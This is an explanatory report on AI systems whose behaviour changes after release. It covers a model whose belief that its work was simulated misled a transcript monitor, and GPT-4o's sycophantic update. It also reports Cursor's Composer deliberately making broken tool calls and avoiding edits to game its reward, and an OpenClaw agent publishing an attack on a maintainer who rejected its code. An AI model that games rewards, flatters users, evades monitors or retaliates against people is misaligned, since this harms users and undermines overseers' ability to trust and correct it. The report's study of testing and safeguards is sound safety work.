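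A model's mistaken belief can also mislead the software that checks its work. Anthropic tested a monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the actions are finished. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and this misled the monitor too.

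### Gemini and the present year

Google's Gemini 3 has made the same inference in ordinary conversation. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model offline before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it had access to live information, and described itself as having "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

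After release, Gemini 3 Pro did not always treat the current date as real, even with search. In February 2026 a user asked it who led the US Department of War. It gave the right name, but its displayed reasoning treated news from 2026 as a possible alternate reality or satire. Asked about another recent event, it described the search results as almost certainly simulated and took the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. When asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, it considered treating 2026 as a fictional setting or the question as a request for predictions.

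The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer. Grading only the answers would therefore have missed the problem, just as asking a model for the current year doesn't reveal which tense it uses. In a conversation, the problem mainly wastes computation. An agent that treats the present as hypothetical could also take fewer precautions with real accounts and files, but these conversations do not show Gemini doing so.

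Models can also write outdated information into code. In a forum thread titled *Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade*, a developer complains that the model kept writing the name of an older Gemini model into programs, despite a link to current documentation. This is one person's report, and supplying a link does not guarantee that the model read the page. However, Google Cloud warns developers that Gemini 3 may rely on its own knowledge when that conflicts with the context. Developers can counter this by stating the date and the training cutoff in their instructions, but instructions such as "Remember it is 2025 this year", a line suggested for Gemini 3 Flash, can also go out of date.

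### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A new release can correct a model's stale beliefs, but it can also change how the model behaves. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data.

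One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard tests did not reveal the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable results. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people may enjoy flattery that does them no good.

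The new behaviour was in the shared weights, so it reached people across ChatGPT, and starting a new chat would not have removed it. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI revised the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the change because it had kept the old weights, but restoring them could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

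No one has proven which part of the update caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for versions that each left out one change. It had seen stored memories about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. The fault was already present when OpenAI tested the update, though OpenAI did not detect it, so the episode does not show that a deployed model's values drift by themselves. Still, users saw the product's character change within two days while its name stayed the same.

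### Retraining on live use

Cursor's coding model, Composer, changes far more often. In a five-hour training cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into reward signals and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor had already applied the method to Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

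The updates improved the measures that Cursor reports. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These modest gains among real users show that training on live use can work, but they do not show whether the model's honesty, refusals or behaviour outside coding changed.

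Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which training rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one, Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer incorrectly called one of the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Composer could therefore avoid a negative score on a task it was likely to fail by making a broken call, and it learned to do this deliberately. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

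In the other case, the reward depended partly on the quality of the model's edits but did not penalize it for code it did not write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Asking before a risky edit is often the careful choice, so somebody who read only a few conversations might have concluded that the model had become more considerate. The decline in editing appeared in statistics across many sessions.

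Both habits persisted in weights that many users shared, until later training changed them. They affected what the model did rather than what it knew about software. They may have been narrow responses to a faulty score or signs of a broader tendency to avoid blame, which would matter in other work too. To find out, Cursor would have to test the affected versions on tasks where this reward had never applied.

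Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because real users want their work done and each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report. That is plausible for code, which people run and often have to repair. The argument is weaker when a fault pleases the user, as it did in GPT-4o, or harms someone else. Cursor expects agents to work longer between user replies, so it would have fewer but more complete judgements to learn from. It is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which could lead customers' models to change in different ways.

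### What current assistants keep

Like Claude Code's notes, the memory in most current assistants is stored text. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on April 10, 2025 (Lopez, 2025, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*). Jain and colleagues found that such features can make an assistant more agreeable. They suggest letting users moderate personalisation in long conversations (MIT EECS, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*).

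OpenClaw is a program for running AI agents. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that keep daily journals, a selected long-term memory, records of unfinished work and firm written rules. Another file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and boundaries. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide* explains that the software inserts this plain-text file into the system prompt before every message, without fine-tuning. An agent with permission to edit the file can therefore change the description of its own character.

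### An agent with an editable personality

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) examines how this could have happened. By then, the agent's operator had come forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports.

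The operator said the agent worked with little supervision, usually in response to messages of five to ten words. Its SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and had instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down when it was right. The file also had an instruction not to be "an asshole", so the attack broke one of its few explicit prohibitions. The file ended with an invitation for the agent to update it as the agent learned who it was.

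Shambaugh considers three explanations:

- The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval. He gives this a 75% chance. The agent's research, post and later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and some of the writing appeared too quickly for a person to have produced it.
- The operator ordered the post or approved it, to which he gives 20%. The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout that period and waited six days to come forward.
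- A person wrote the post while pretending to be an agent, or prompted it by hand in a chat. He gives this 5%.

Even if the first explanation is right, it is unclear whether the agent's character had drifted. The operator may have written the combative lines, some of which contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The agent may also have added lines. OpenClaw's default file encourages this, several passages read like AI writing, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, and could have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent wrote others.

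The personality file stayed on the agent's virtual machine between sessions, even as the operator switched between several models from different companies. Each model would have received the same description of who it was supposed to be. Restoring or retesting any one model's weights would therefore have left the file unchanged, whereas a person could have rewritten it in a minute.

The case also shows a limit of legible memory. Anyone could read the final file, but there was no public record of its earlier versions and no log of the agent's activity outside the code-hosting site GitHub. Dated copies would have shown when each line appeared and might have shown who added it, but they would not have proved that those lines caused the attack. Researchers could test that by giving the same models the default file and the edited one, rejecting the same piece of code many times, and comparing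 how often the agents retaliate.

### Personas that users carried between chats

In 2025, users began carrying AI characters from one chat to another. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts of people who said they had "awakened" their chatbot. Many of the characters shared an interest in spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, so she called them spiral personas. They appeared most often in GPT-4o. Users then moved some of them to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

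Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text that helped these personas spread. A seed is a short prompt that makes a model produce a persona of this general type. A spore is a longer collection of information about one particular persona, which lets a user recreate it in a new chat. Users shared guides to making spores, posted seeds on Reddit and set up websites and discussion groups. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later ChatGPT model, and about half produced a persona with the expected style.

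The personas could persist without any change to the model's weights. Their text was stored in posts, files and sometimes ChatGPT's own memory, and users who had become attached to them kept pasting it in. Deleting one chat would have done little when copies existed elsewhere and a user wanted the character back. Some of the personas' manifestos were written with the stated aim of entering the training data of future models. Training on them could carry the character into the weights, but publishing a manifesto does not show that any model learned from it.

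The cause of the wave is unclear. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sharp rise at the beginning of April. Users credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats, but that feature arrived on April 10, after the rise had begun, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update came later still. Both are therefore unlikely to be the original cause, though either could have helped the personas last or spread. Lopez suspects an earlier update on March 27, but the timing does not establish this, because a popular post or a well-made seed could have produced a similar rise.

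Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when a persona encourages a user's false beliefs and leads the user to create more personas. She estimates that most cases fit this description, but says that many are fairly benign and that it is still unclear what she was looking at. She found her cases by searching for people who posted about their chatbots, which leaves out anyone who kept a persona private or lost interest, so her sample cannot show how common the personas were or how often they did harm. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that the account has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

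The episode supports part of Mallen's argument about values that spread through shared memory, since a character did pass between separate conversations as text. But here people did the copying, and they could see what they copied. If users repost the seeds that produce the most striking characters, those seeds will become more common whether or not the model aims to spread them. An experiment could test this by giving people equally engaging personas, only some of which include a request to be shared, and measuring which ones they pass on.

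## Whether general ability requires lasting learning

Developers will probably keep weights frozen as long as frozen-weight agents can do the work customers want. If some valuable work needs lasting learning, competition will push companies towards agents that change during use, even if they are harder to test. People with severe amnesia give a first indication of how much a person can do without new lasting memories.

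### Intelligence without new memories

In 1953 a surgeon tried to relieve Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., formed almost no such memories for the rest of his life, but his intelligence survived. Scoville and Milner reported in 1957 that he had an above-average IQ of 112. He conversed normally, still knew most of what he had learned before the operation, and could hold a number in mind until something distracted him. He later had a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, which he could do even though he could not describe the place where he worked.

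H.M. could still learn in some ways. Over three days of practice he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having tried before. In 2004 Skotko and colleagues gave him crosswords, his lifelong hobby. They concluded that he could pick up new facts, at least temporarily, if he could attach them to something he had known before the operation.

People whose memory for events is damaged early in life can still learn a great deal. In 1997 Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with developmental amnesia, caused by damage to the hippocampus at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably find their way around, keep appointments or recount their day. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low-average to average range. A general education is therefore possible with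 a very poor memory for events, provided that the person can still learn facts in some other way. A frozen model has no other way to retain new facts until its developers train the next version.

Outside aids can restore a good deal of independence to people with amnesia. The neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson and her colleagues described J.C., a law student who became severely amnesic after a brain haemorrhage. His memory did not recover, but he built up a system of alarms, diaries and voice recordings, and came to live alone and earn a living repairing chairs. Such a system works only if the person records the right thing and has some prompt to look at it later. These aids therefore suit appointments better than law, where much of the skill is noticing that an old case is relevant.

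These cases apply only partly to language models. H.M. could hold a few items in mind at once, while a current model can read a million tokens and has far more trained knowledge than any person. It can finish long pieces of work that H.M. would have lost track of within minutes. But the model is worse off at learning skills. Samuel Knoche notes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that people with amnesia still improve at skills such as mirror tracing, whereas practice does not change a model's frozen weights.

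### A memory score of zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences".

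Of the ten points for memory storage, four are for linking unrelated things, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one test, the AI meets several fictional people and answers questions about them after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In another, a user asks it always to use the Oxford comma, and a week later the testers check whether it does so without a reminder. Testing must take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

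Under these rules, a frozen model with no memory store must score zero, so the score doesn't measure how much the design limits the model in practice. An agent with a notes file would probably pass the comma test, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail to scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. For long-term memory, they suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

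Equal weighting also allows a system with no memory storage to reach 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, and recommend reporting all ten scores because a high total could conceal this kind of "amnesia". H.M. would likewise have scored well on reasoning and close to zero on memory storage.

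Both models are now old, and their successors do much better at learning within a task. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an agent explores an unfamiliar environment and has to work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Much of the apparent inability to learn thus came from the software around the model. The test does not show whether an agent can build up expertise over months, which is the kind of learning Hendrycks and colleagues mean.

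### Learning a new field from a textbook

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects future AI to work more like the brain, argues that some learning cannot happen in a context window. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it, he imagines developers training a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks or develop the subject further.

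Byrnes bases this on how a model processes text. To produce each token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. A reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. If such a chain of new concepts is longer than the layers can work through, the model never reaches the end of it. Byrnes thinks writing notes does not help, because the notes are just more text that the model has to make sense of from the beginning for every token. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week is easy to understand by the sixth.

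Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network has 100 layers and needs 20 to work out each new concept from the ones before it. It can then work through a chain of five concepts in one pass. If eigenvectors are seventh in the chain, one pass will not reach them. But the model might write a note that explains eigenvectors in familiar terms, as arrows that change length but do not turn when space is stretched. The next pass could start from that note.

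One commenter makes essentially this reply, arguing that written reasoning lets results from the last layers return to the first ones as text, and that training could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain such explanations, and that no possible text would teach eigenvectors to this model within one pass. They disagree about whether a short description can give a model enough understanding to do new mathematics. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this. Another participant thinks the limit is specific to the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, and that a design with the right kind of internal feedback could in principle escape it with fixed weights.

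Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes instead cites the billions of dollars that companies spend on pretraining data, models' difficulties with unusual private code, and mathematicians' reports that models had not produced useful new concepts. These observations date from early 2026, and AI mathematics has advanced quickly since then, so the mathematicians' reports are weak evidence about current models, though the depth argument does not depend on them. A smaller version of the experiment would be informative. Researchers could remove one narrow field from the training data, then compare a frozen model that has the field's textbooks and unlimited notes with a copy trained on the same textbooks.

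Byrnes's claim, if correct, matters most for work at the edge of knowledge, because most jobs do not require anyone to invent a field. The commenter argues that even AI research may not need learning this deep, because it already has well-developed concepts and many improvements that are easy to find.

### Notes and frequent releases

HunterJay, a forum writer, argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that text can provide enough lasting learning for ordinary jobs. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, which stay in its context, and longer documentation, which it can open when needed. When a new model comes out, it inherits both and compresses them. Coding agents already work this way. HunterJay thinks they do it poorly because it is hard for an agent to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will read the note.

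HunterJay estimates how long the space for memories would last. In the example, a model with a one-million-token context reserves half for the current task and half for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the space in 50 days, by which time a better model may be available. HunterJay calls this close to a worst case. An agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day would take 500 days to fill the same space.

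This arithmetic assumes that an agent can tell what is worth keeping. A million tokens can hold weeks of notes, but Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* calculates that they hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten billion tokens would hold eight months of screenshots, and about 40 million might cover several months if text and audio are enough to capture the work. Anything an expert learns but cannot put into words is likely to be missing from the notes. In experiments with growing memories, agents also leaked more private details, and summaries lost important qualifications. The 50-day estimate does not account for either problem.

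HunterJay proposes training models to write better notes. After finishing a task, a model would write notes, and fresh copies with those notes in their context would attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. Training would reward the combined results and penalise length. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. HunterJay has not tested the method and mentions a safety risk, which is that models would learn to write notes so dense that people would struggle to read them, even though they would still be text.

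The essay also likens each new model release to evolution, which raised human intelligence over many generations, and accepts that a deployed model has no equivalent of the slow brain changes that store long-term memories. It argues that people need those changes because working memory holds only about ten items, whereas a model could keep years of notes at hand and get new weights every few months. That argument works for public knowledge, which can enter the next model's training data. A company's private knowledge usually would not, so the agent would have to rely on its notes for that knowledge as long as the company used the agent.

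### Learning in the weights

Knoche accepts that notes and long contexts might be enough, but thinks that learning in the weights may arrive sooner than most people assume. He relies mainly on two research designs. Titans adds a memory module that adjusts its weights during use in response to surprising input. Hope goes further by updating parts of the network at different speeds, so that the slower parts can gradually absorb new information.

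The result closest to Byrnes's question concerns Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. A standard model that learned them one after the other in its context forgot the first when it started on the second. A version of a Llama model with three levels of Hope's memory did almost as well as if it had learned only one. This is an improvement in retention, but learning a language mostly means learning new names for familiar ideas, not the new ideas that linear algebra requires.

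The experiments used small models, the largest having 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion for the full Hope design. Knoche describes his review of the research as shallow. A commenter adds that the main shortage may be of training data that shows someone failing, getting feedback and improving, since books and web pages contain little of it.

Because separate weights for every user would be expensive to run, Knoche expects such learning to appear first in updates that many users share, and at companies that would pay for a model trained continually on their own code and documents. HunterJay sees a further problem with private copies, because the company has to repeat the training each time a better general model comes out or stay a version behind. The company could move a text file to the new model the same day.

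### What researchers expect

*Perspectives on continual learning*, part of the 2026 series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, reports a survey of AI safety researchers. Ten people replied, and one asked the organisers not to publish their answers. The five who agreed to be named included two doctoral students, an undergraduate research fellow, and staff at Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems. Not everyone answered every question.

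| Statement | Number who answered | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Continual-learning agents will be widespread within three years | 7 | 5 put the chance below 50%, including 3 below 30% |
| The first transformative AIs will be continual learners | 6 | 4 put the chance above 50%, including 3 above 70% |
| Continual-learning agents based on language models will reflect on their goals | 9 | 8 expected this |
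| Reflection will cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents | 7 | 3 expected this |

"Transformative" here meant able to do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The highest and lowest answers to each of the three forecasting questions were 70 percentage points apart. Everyone agreed that continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through fine-tuning. The split between the last two rows matches the dispute over Herd's argument, in which many people accept that agents will think about their goals but doubt that this will change those goals much.

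This is a small, selected group, and one changed answer would turn four out of six into an even split. The organisers call the survey "fairly low-effort" and say that a better one would include more established experts. The respondents also read an early draft, and two of them thought its definition of continual learning seemed to require changes to the weights. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given about 65% to working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another thought that AI companies' internal agents might already share a lot through code and instruction files.

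Prominent forecasters disagree just as widely. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regard the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the problem is easier than it looks. Patel's median estimate is that AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted in February 2026 that skills files and context would be good enough within the year. Patel and Mowshowitz are partly answering different questions, since an agent could be good enough for most employers and still learn much less easily than a person.

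### How long frozen weights may last

Agents that keep notes are already replacing agents that remember nothing between sessions, as one would expect from Herd's premise about useful memory. Frozen weights will probably last longer, because shared weights are cheap to run, text memory is easy to move between models, and a new release every few months supplies much of what a deployed model could not learn. This arrangement could plausibly continue for several more years in most commercial agents, but expert opinion varies too widely to support a firm date.

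The first models whose weights change during use will probably be shared ones that a company retrains centrally, as Cursor does, followed by private copies for large customers. Private copies would arrive sooner if there were a cheap way to run separate weights for each customer, or clear evidence that Byrnes is right about new fields. AI companies want agents that can do original research, so such evidence would give them a strong reason to pay for whatever that requires. They could use these agents internally well before offering them to anyone else.

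## How testers, developers and regulators deal with systems that change

Six months after a model's release, one customer's agent may have hundreds of notes about invoices and another's hundreds about chemistry. The model's evaluators will not have tested either agent.

### How a test result loses force

If an agent's weights are frozen, the original test result still describes the agent with its memory erased. Testers can then measure the memory's effect by running the same tests with and without it. If the weights have changed, the original result describes a model that no longer exists unless the developer kept a copy.

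The safeguards around a model also go out of date. Developers set up monitors using the version of the model they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a monitor may later raise false alarms about inputs the system has learned to handle, and miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release. Testers may also not think to measure what changes. In one case the paper cites, developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and the model became more likely to mention goblins.

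Testers cannot easily reproduce months of use in advance. They could fill a memory store with as much text as a working agent collects, but Redwood Research doubts this would be realistic. A real store builds up through a long chain of events in which some notes survive and others do not, and a harmful value might spread only through such a chain.

The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long they expect a result to hold and what should trigger a new test. It also proposes limits on drift and detailed logs of what a model learned in use. It does not describe any of these measures as fully developed.

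### Testing the course of change

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which they call its behavioural trajectory. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long periods of simulated work and map the behaviours they end up with. After release, they would forecast how the behaviour of each working copy would change.

The simulated work takes place in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Evaluators script some of the inputs, including attacks. Others come from simulated users who react to the agent's answers, or from the agent's own choices. The agent learns from all of these as it would in real use. At regular intervals, the sandbox tests the agent with learning switched off, so that it cannot learn from the tests. The experiments on office assistants did something similar on a small scale, using saved copies of a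 growing memory.

Each run produces records of the agent's state, what it encountered next and how it then behaved. Researchers could train a monitor on these records to predict an agent's later behavior. Given the agent's current memory and likely tasks, the monitor might estimate the chance that the agent will refuse fewer than 95% of harmful requests a month from now. It should also report its uncertainty and flag inputs that look like an attempt to steer the agent.

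Forecasts of this kind, like long-range weather forecasts, could fail if small differences grow quickly. Two agents whose notes differ by one sentence might then behave very differently after a thousand tasks. An agent could also fall into a rare pattern that its own notes then reinforce. The simulated customer-service agent that started giving unjustified refunds behaved normally for its first 50 conversations, so testers who stopped a sandbox run there would have seen nothing wrong.

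Good test runs cannot rule out a danger, although a single bad run is enough to prove that one exists. If 300 independent runs all end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 agents in use would produce 1,000 failures. This estimate assumes that simulated users behave like real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore ask developers to choose ways of learning that testers can predict. Under a contractive update rule, for example, two slightly different agents become more alike as they learn. Developers could also cap how much experience an agent accumulates, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses learning or restores an earlier state when forecasts become unreliable. The researchers argue against relying on output filters alone, because filters may miss new abilities or detect them too late. The full scheme is still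 a research plan, and its value depends on how predictable real agents are.

### A drift limit at work

A simple drift limit needs a fixed set of tests, a maximum change and a rule for what happens when the agent exceeds that maximum. Suppose a company updates an agent every week and tests each version on the same 1,000 harmful requests, counting each request the agent complies with as a failure. The original version fails 20 times. One rule blocks any update that adds more than 10 failures to the previous version's total. A second rule blocks any update that brings the total to more than 30 above the original's. If each update adds eight failures, the first rule never blocks an update, but the second blocks the fourth, which would bring the total to 52.

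| Version | Failures | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 28 | +8, passes | +8, passes |
| Update 2 | 36 | +8, passes | +16, passes |
| Update 3 | 44 | +8, passes | +24, passes |
| Update 4 | 52 | +8, passes | +32, fails |
| Update 12 | 116 | +8, passes | +96, fails |

With only the first rule, the company would release all 12 updates, and the agent would comply with nearly six times as many harmful requests as it did at the start. The second rule stops the fourth update. The company would then keep version 3 in service, run a full evaluation and look for the cause.

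Comparing results with those of the original version also helps testers distinguish drift from chance. If the model's answers vary at random, two runs of the original could easily differ by six failures, so a rise of eight looks like chance but a rise of 32 does not.

The company could still undermine the second rule by treating each version that passes a full evaluation as the new original. The agent could then keep drifting by up to 30 failures between one full evaluation and the next. For an agent with frozen weights and a notes file, the natural baseline is the same agent with an empty file, which the company can recreate at any time.

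Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They updated two programs that plan a car's path, using logs of real driving. Each program trained on seven groups of traffic situations, one after another. A standard measure of forgetting, backward transfer, compares a program's final score on a group with its score just after it trained on that group. The full change since deployment has another component:

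final change from the original = average change just after learning each group + 6/7 × backward transfer.

The factor is 6/7 because no training follows the last group. Backward transfer showed no detectable change across 12 runs of one program, PlanTF. Yet at the end of all 12 runs, PlanTF drove worse in simulation than the original. On average, the decline was already present right after PlanTF trained on each group. Backward transfer measures change from that point, so it did not reflect the decline.

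The results also depended on the test. A test that needs less computing, which measured how far the planned path lay from the recorded one, rated the updated PlanTF above the original in six of the 12 runs. Averages can also hide losses on individual scenarios. After one series of updates to all its weights, PlanTF failed 19 of the 32 scenarios it had originally passed and passed four it had originally failed. In one run, however, the other program kept its score when Li and colleagues mixed old examples into the training. They trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves and simulated the sequence of updates, so these figures do not describe cars on the road.

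Checking only refusals would also miss other changes, such as a loss of honesty, so the company in the example should add other tests and keep some of them secret.

### Safeguards for stored memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, proposes four principles for agents that keep a record of what they have done:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
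3. The memories should be in a form that people can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

An accurate memory can still mislead an agent. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Later, when somebody asks it to bake biscuits, it walks into the neighbour's flat because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. An owner who could read the robot's memory might notice the misunderstanding and correct it.

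DeChant accepts that an agent's video or long logs may need compressing, as long as people can still question the memory reliably, for instance about whether the agent has ever done a certain thing. People would then depend on another program's summary, and summaries in the memory experiments sometimes contained made-up facts or left out qualifications. Keeping the original record alongside the summary would let people check the summary against it.

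Inspectors need more than readable storage. Some safety researchers want developers to keep Claude Code's arrangement, in which the agent must take a visible step to write a note and people can edit every file. They also ask whether people can tell why a search returned a particular entry, and whether the agent mentions a memory in its reasoning when it uses one.

**User control.** Deletion is the best-supported safeguard, because deleting a false note ends its influence on later sessions unless another copy or summary repeats it. DeChant also favors control over memory because withholding parts of an agent's history could stop it from learning when safety audits take place. Developers cannot easily keep public information from an agent that can search the internet, but the agent's own history may exist only in its memory store.

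**Limits on editing.** An agent that reports its performance from memory could raise its score by changing the record instead of doing better work. This is DeChant's main reason for the fourth principle. Current practice often departs from it, since many agents write and revise their own notes. A complete ban would also prevent useful corrections. In one benchmark, a tool for correcting memories greatly reduced Gemini's unsafe advice, though it made another model worse on some tasks. A reasonable compromise is an append-only record, where the agent can add a correction but software keeps the old entry, and only a person can delete it.

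**Expiry dates.** Lam and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of a memory over time with the formula

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ).

Here t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η (eta) sets how quickly memories fade, and κ (kappa) sets the shape of the decline. Software archives or removes a memory when w falls below a threshold. With η at 30 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.3, an unused memory lasts about 36 days. The web-shop agent's note that the orders table was safe to wipe was three weeks old, so it would still have had a weight of about 0.5. Each retrieval resets t to zero, so a false note in daily use would never expire, even though a rarely needed allergy warning would. An explicit end date on the web-shop note, such as "dummy data until Friday", would have been better. Models in the experiments on outdated documents responded far more reliably to a stated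 expiry than to a date alone.

A provenance record, which shows who supplied each entry and when, lets an agent distinguish its owner's instruction from a sentence on a web page. It also helps investigators. In the MJ Rathbun case, it might have shown which lines of the personality file the agent had added.

**Review and rollback.** Lam and colleagues propose checking each new memory for consistency and permission before storing it. Redwood Research suggests using a copy of the model without access to the shared memory as a monitor, so that a harmful note cannot influence it. This monitor may miss bad actions because it lacks context. Developers could also look for notes that agents cite unusually often, give groups of agents separate memories, and periodically restore an earlier state. Restoring removes a problem only if the earlier state predates it, so developers need to know roughly when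 the problem began.

Experiments support deletion, explicit expiry and some forms of review. The case for provenance and append-only records rests mostly on reasoning and individual incidents.

### What happens to these safeguards in the weights

Most memory safeguards depend on being able to find a separate entry, but training spreads a lesson across many weights that also store other lessons.

| Safeguard | With weight updates |
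|---|---|
| Readable entries | Lost. People can read the training data, but not what the model learned from it. |
| Deleting one item | Unreliable. Information that seemed gone can sometimes be recovered. |
| Limits on the agent's editing | Partly available. Developers can deny it access to training code, but its behaviour may still shape the data. |
| Expiry dates | Lost for individual facts. Developers have to train the model again. |
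| Provenance | Partly available. Logs show which data went into an update, but seldom which example caused an answer. |
| Review before storing | Partly available. Reviewers can screen data, but harmless-looking data can have harmful effects. |
| Rollback | Available if developers keep old weights, but it removes good lessons along with bad ones. |

Storing an update in a separate adapter lets developers remove the whole update, but not individual lessons within it.

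Researchers have suggested ways to recover some of this control. A second model could study which answers earned high scores and write the lessons into the system prompt, where people can read them. This performs less well than training the weights, and one prompt could not hold every lesson, so developers might reserve it for lessons that affect safety. Alternatively, the updated model could write each answer until its word choices differ from the original model's by more than a set total, and the original model would then take over. This would limit drift in every answer, but running both models might cost too much.

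### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began working on rules for learning software before language-model agents existed. Its 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. The agency had typically authorised only locked algorithms, and it acknowledged that traditional device regulation was not designed for adaptive ones. By this definition, an agent with frozen weights and a notes file is not locked, because its answers change with its notes.

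Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to obtain approval for future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain:

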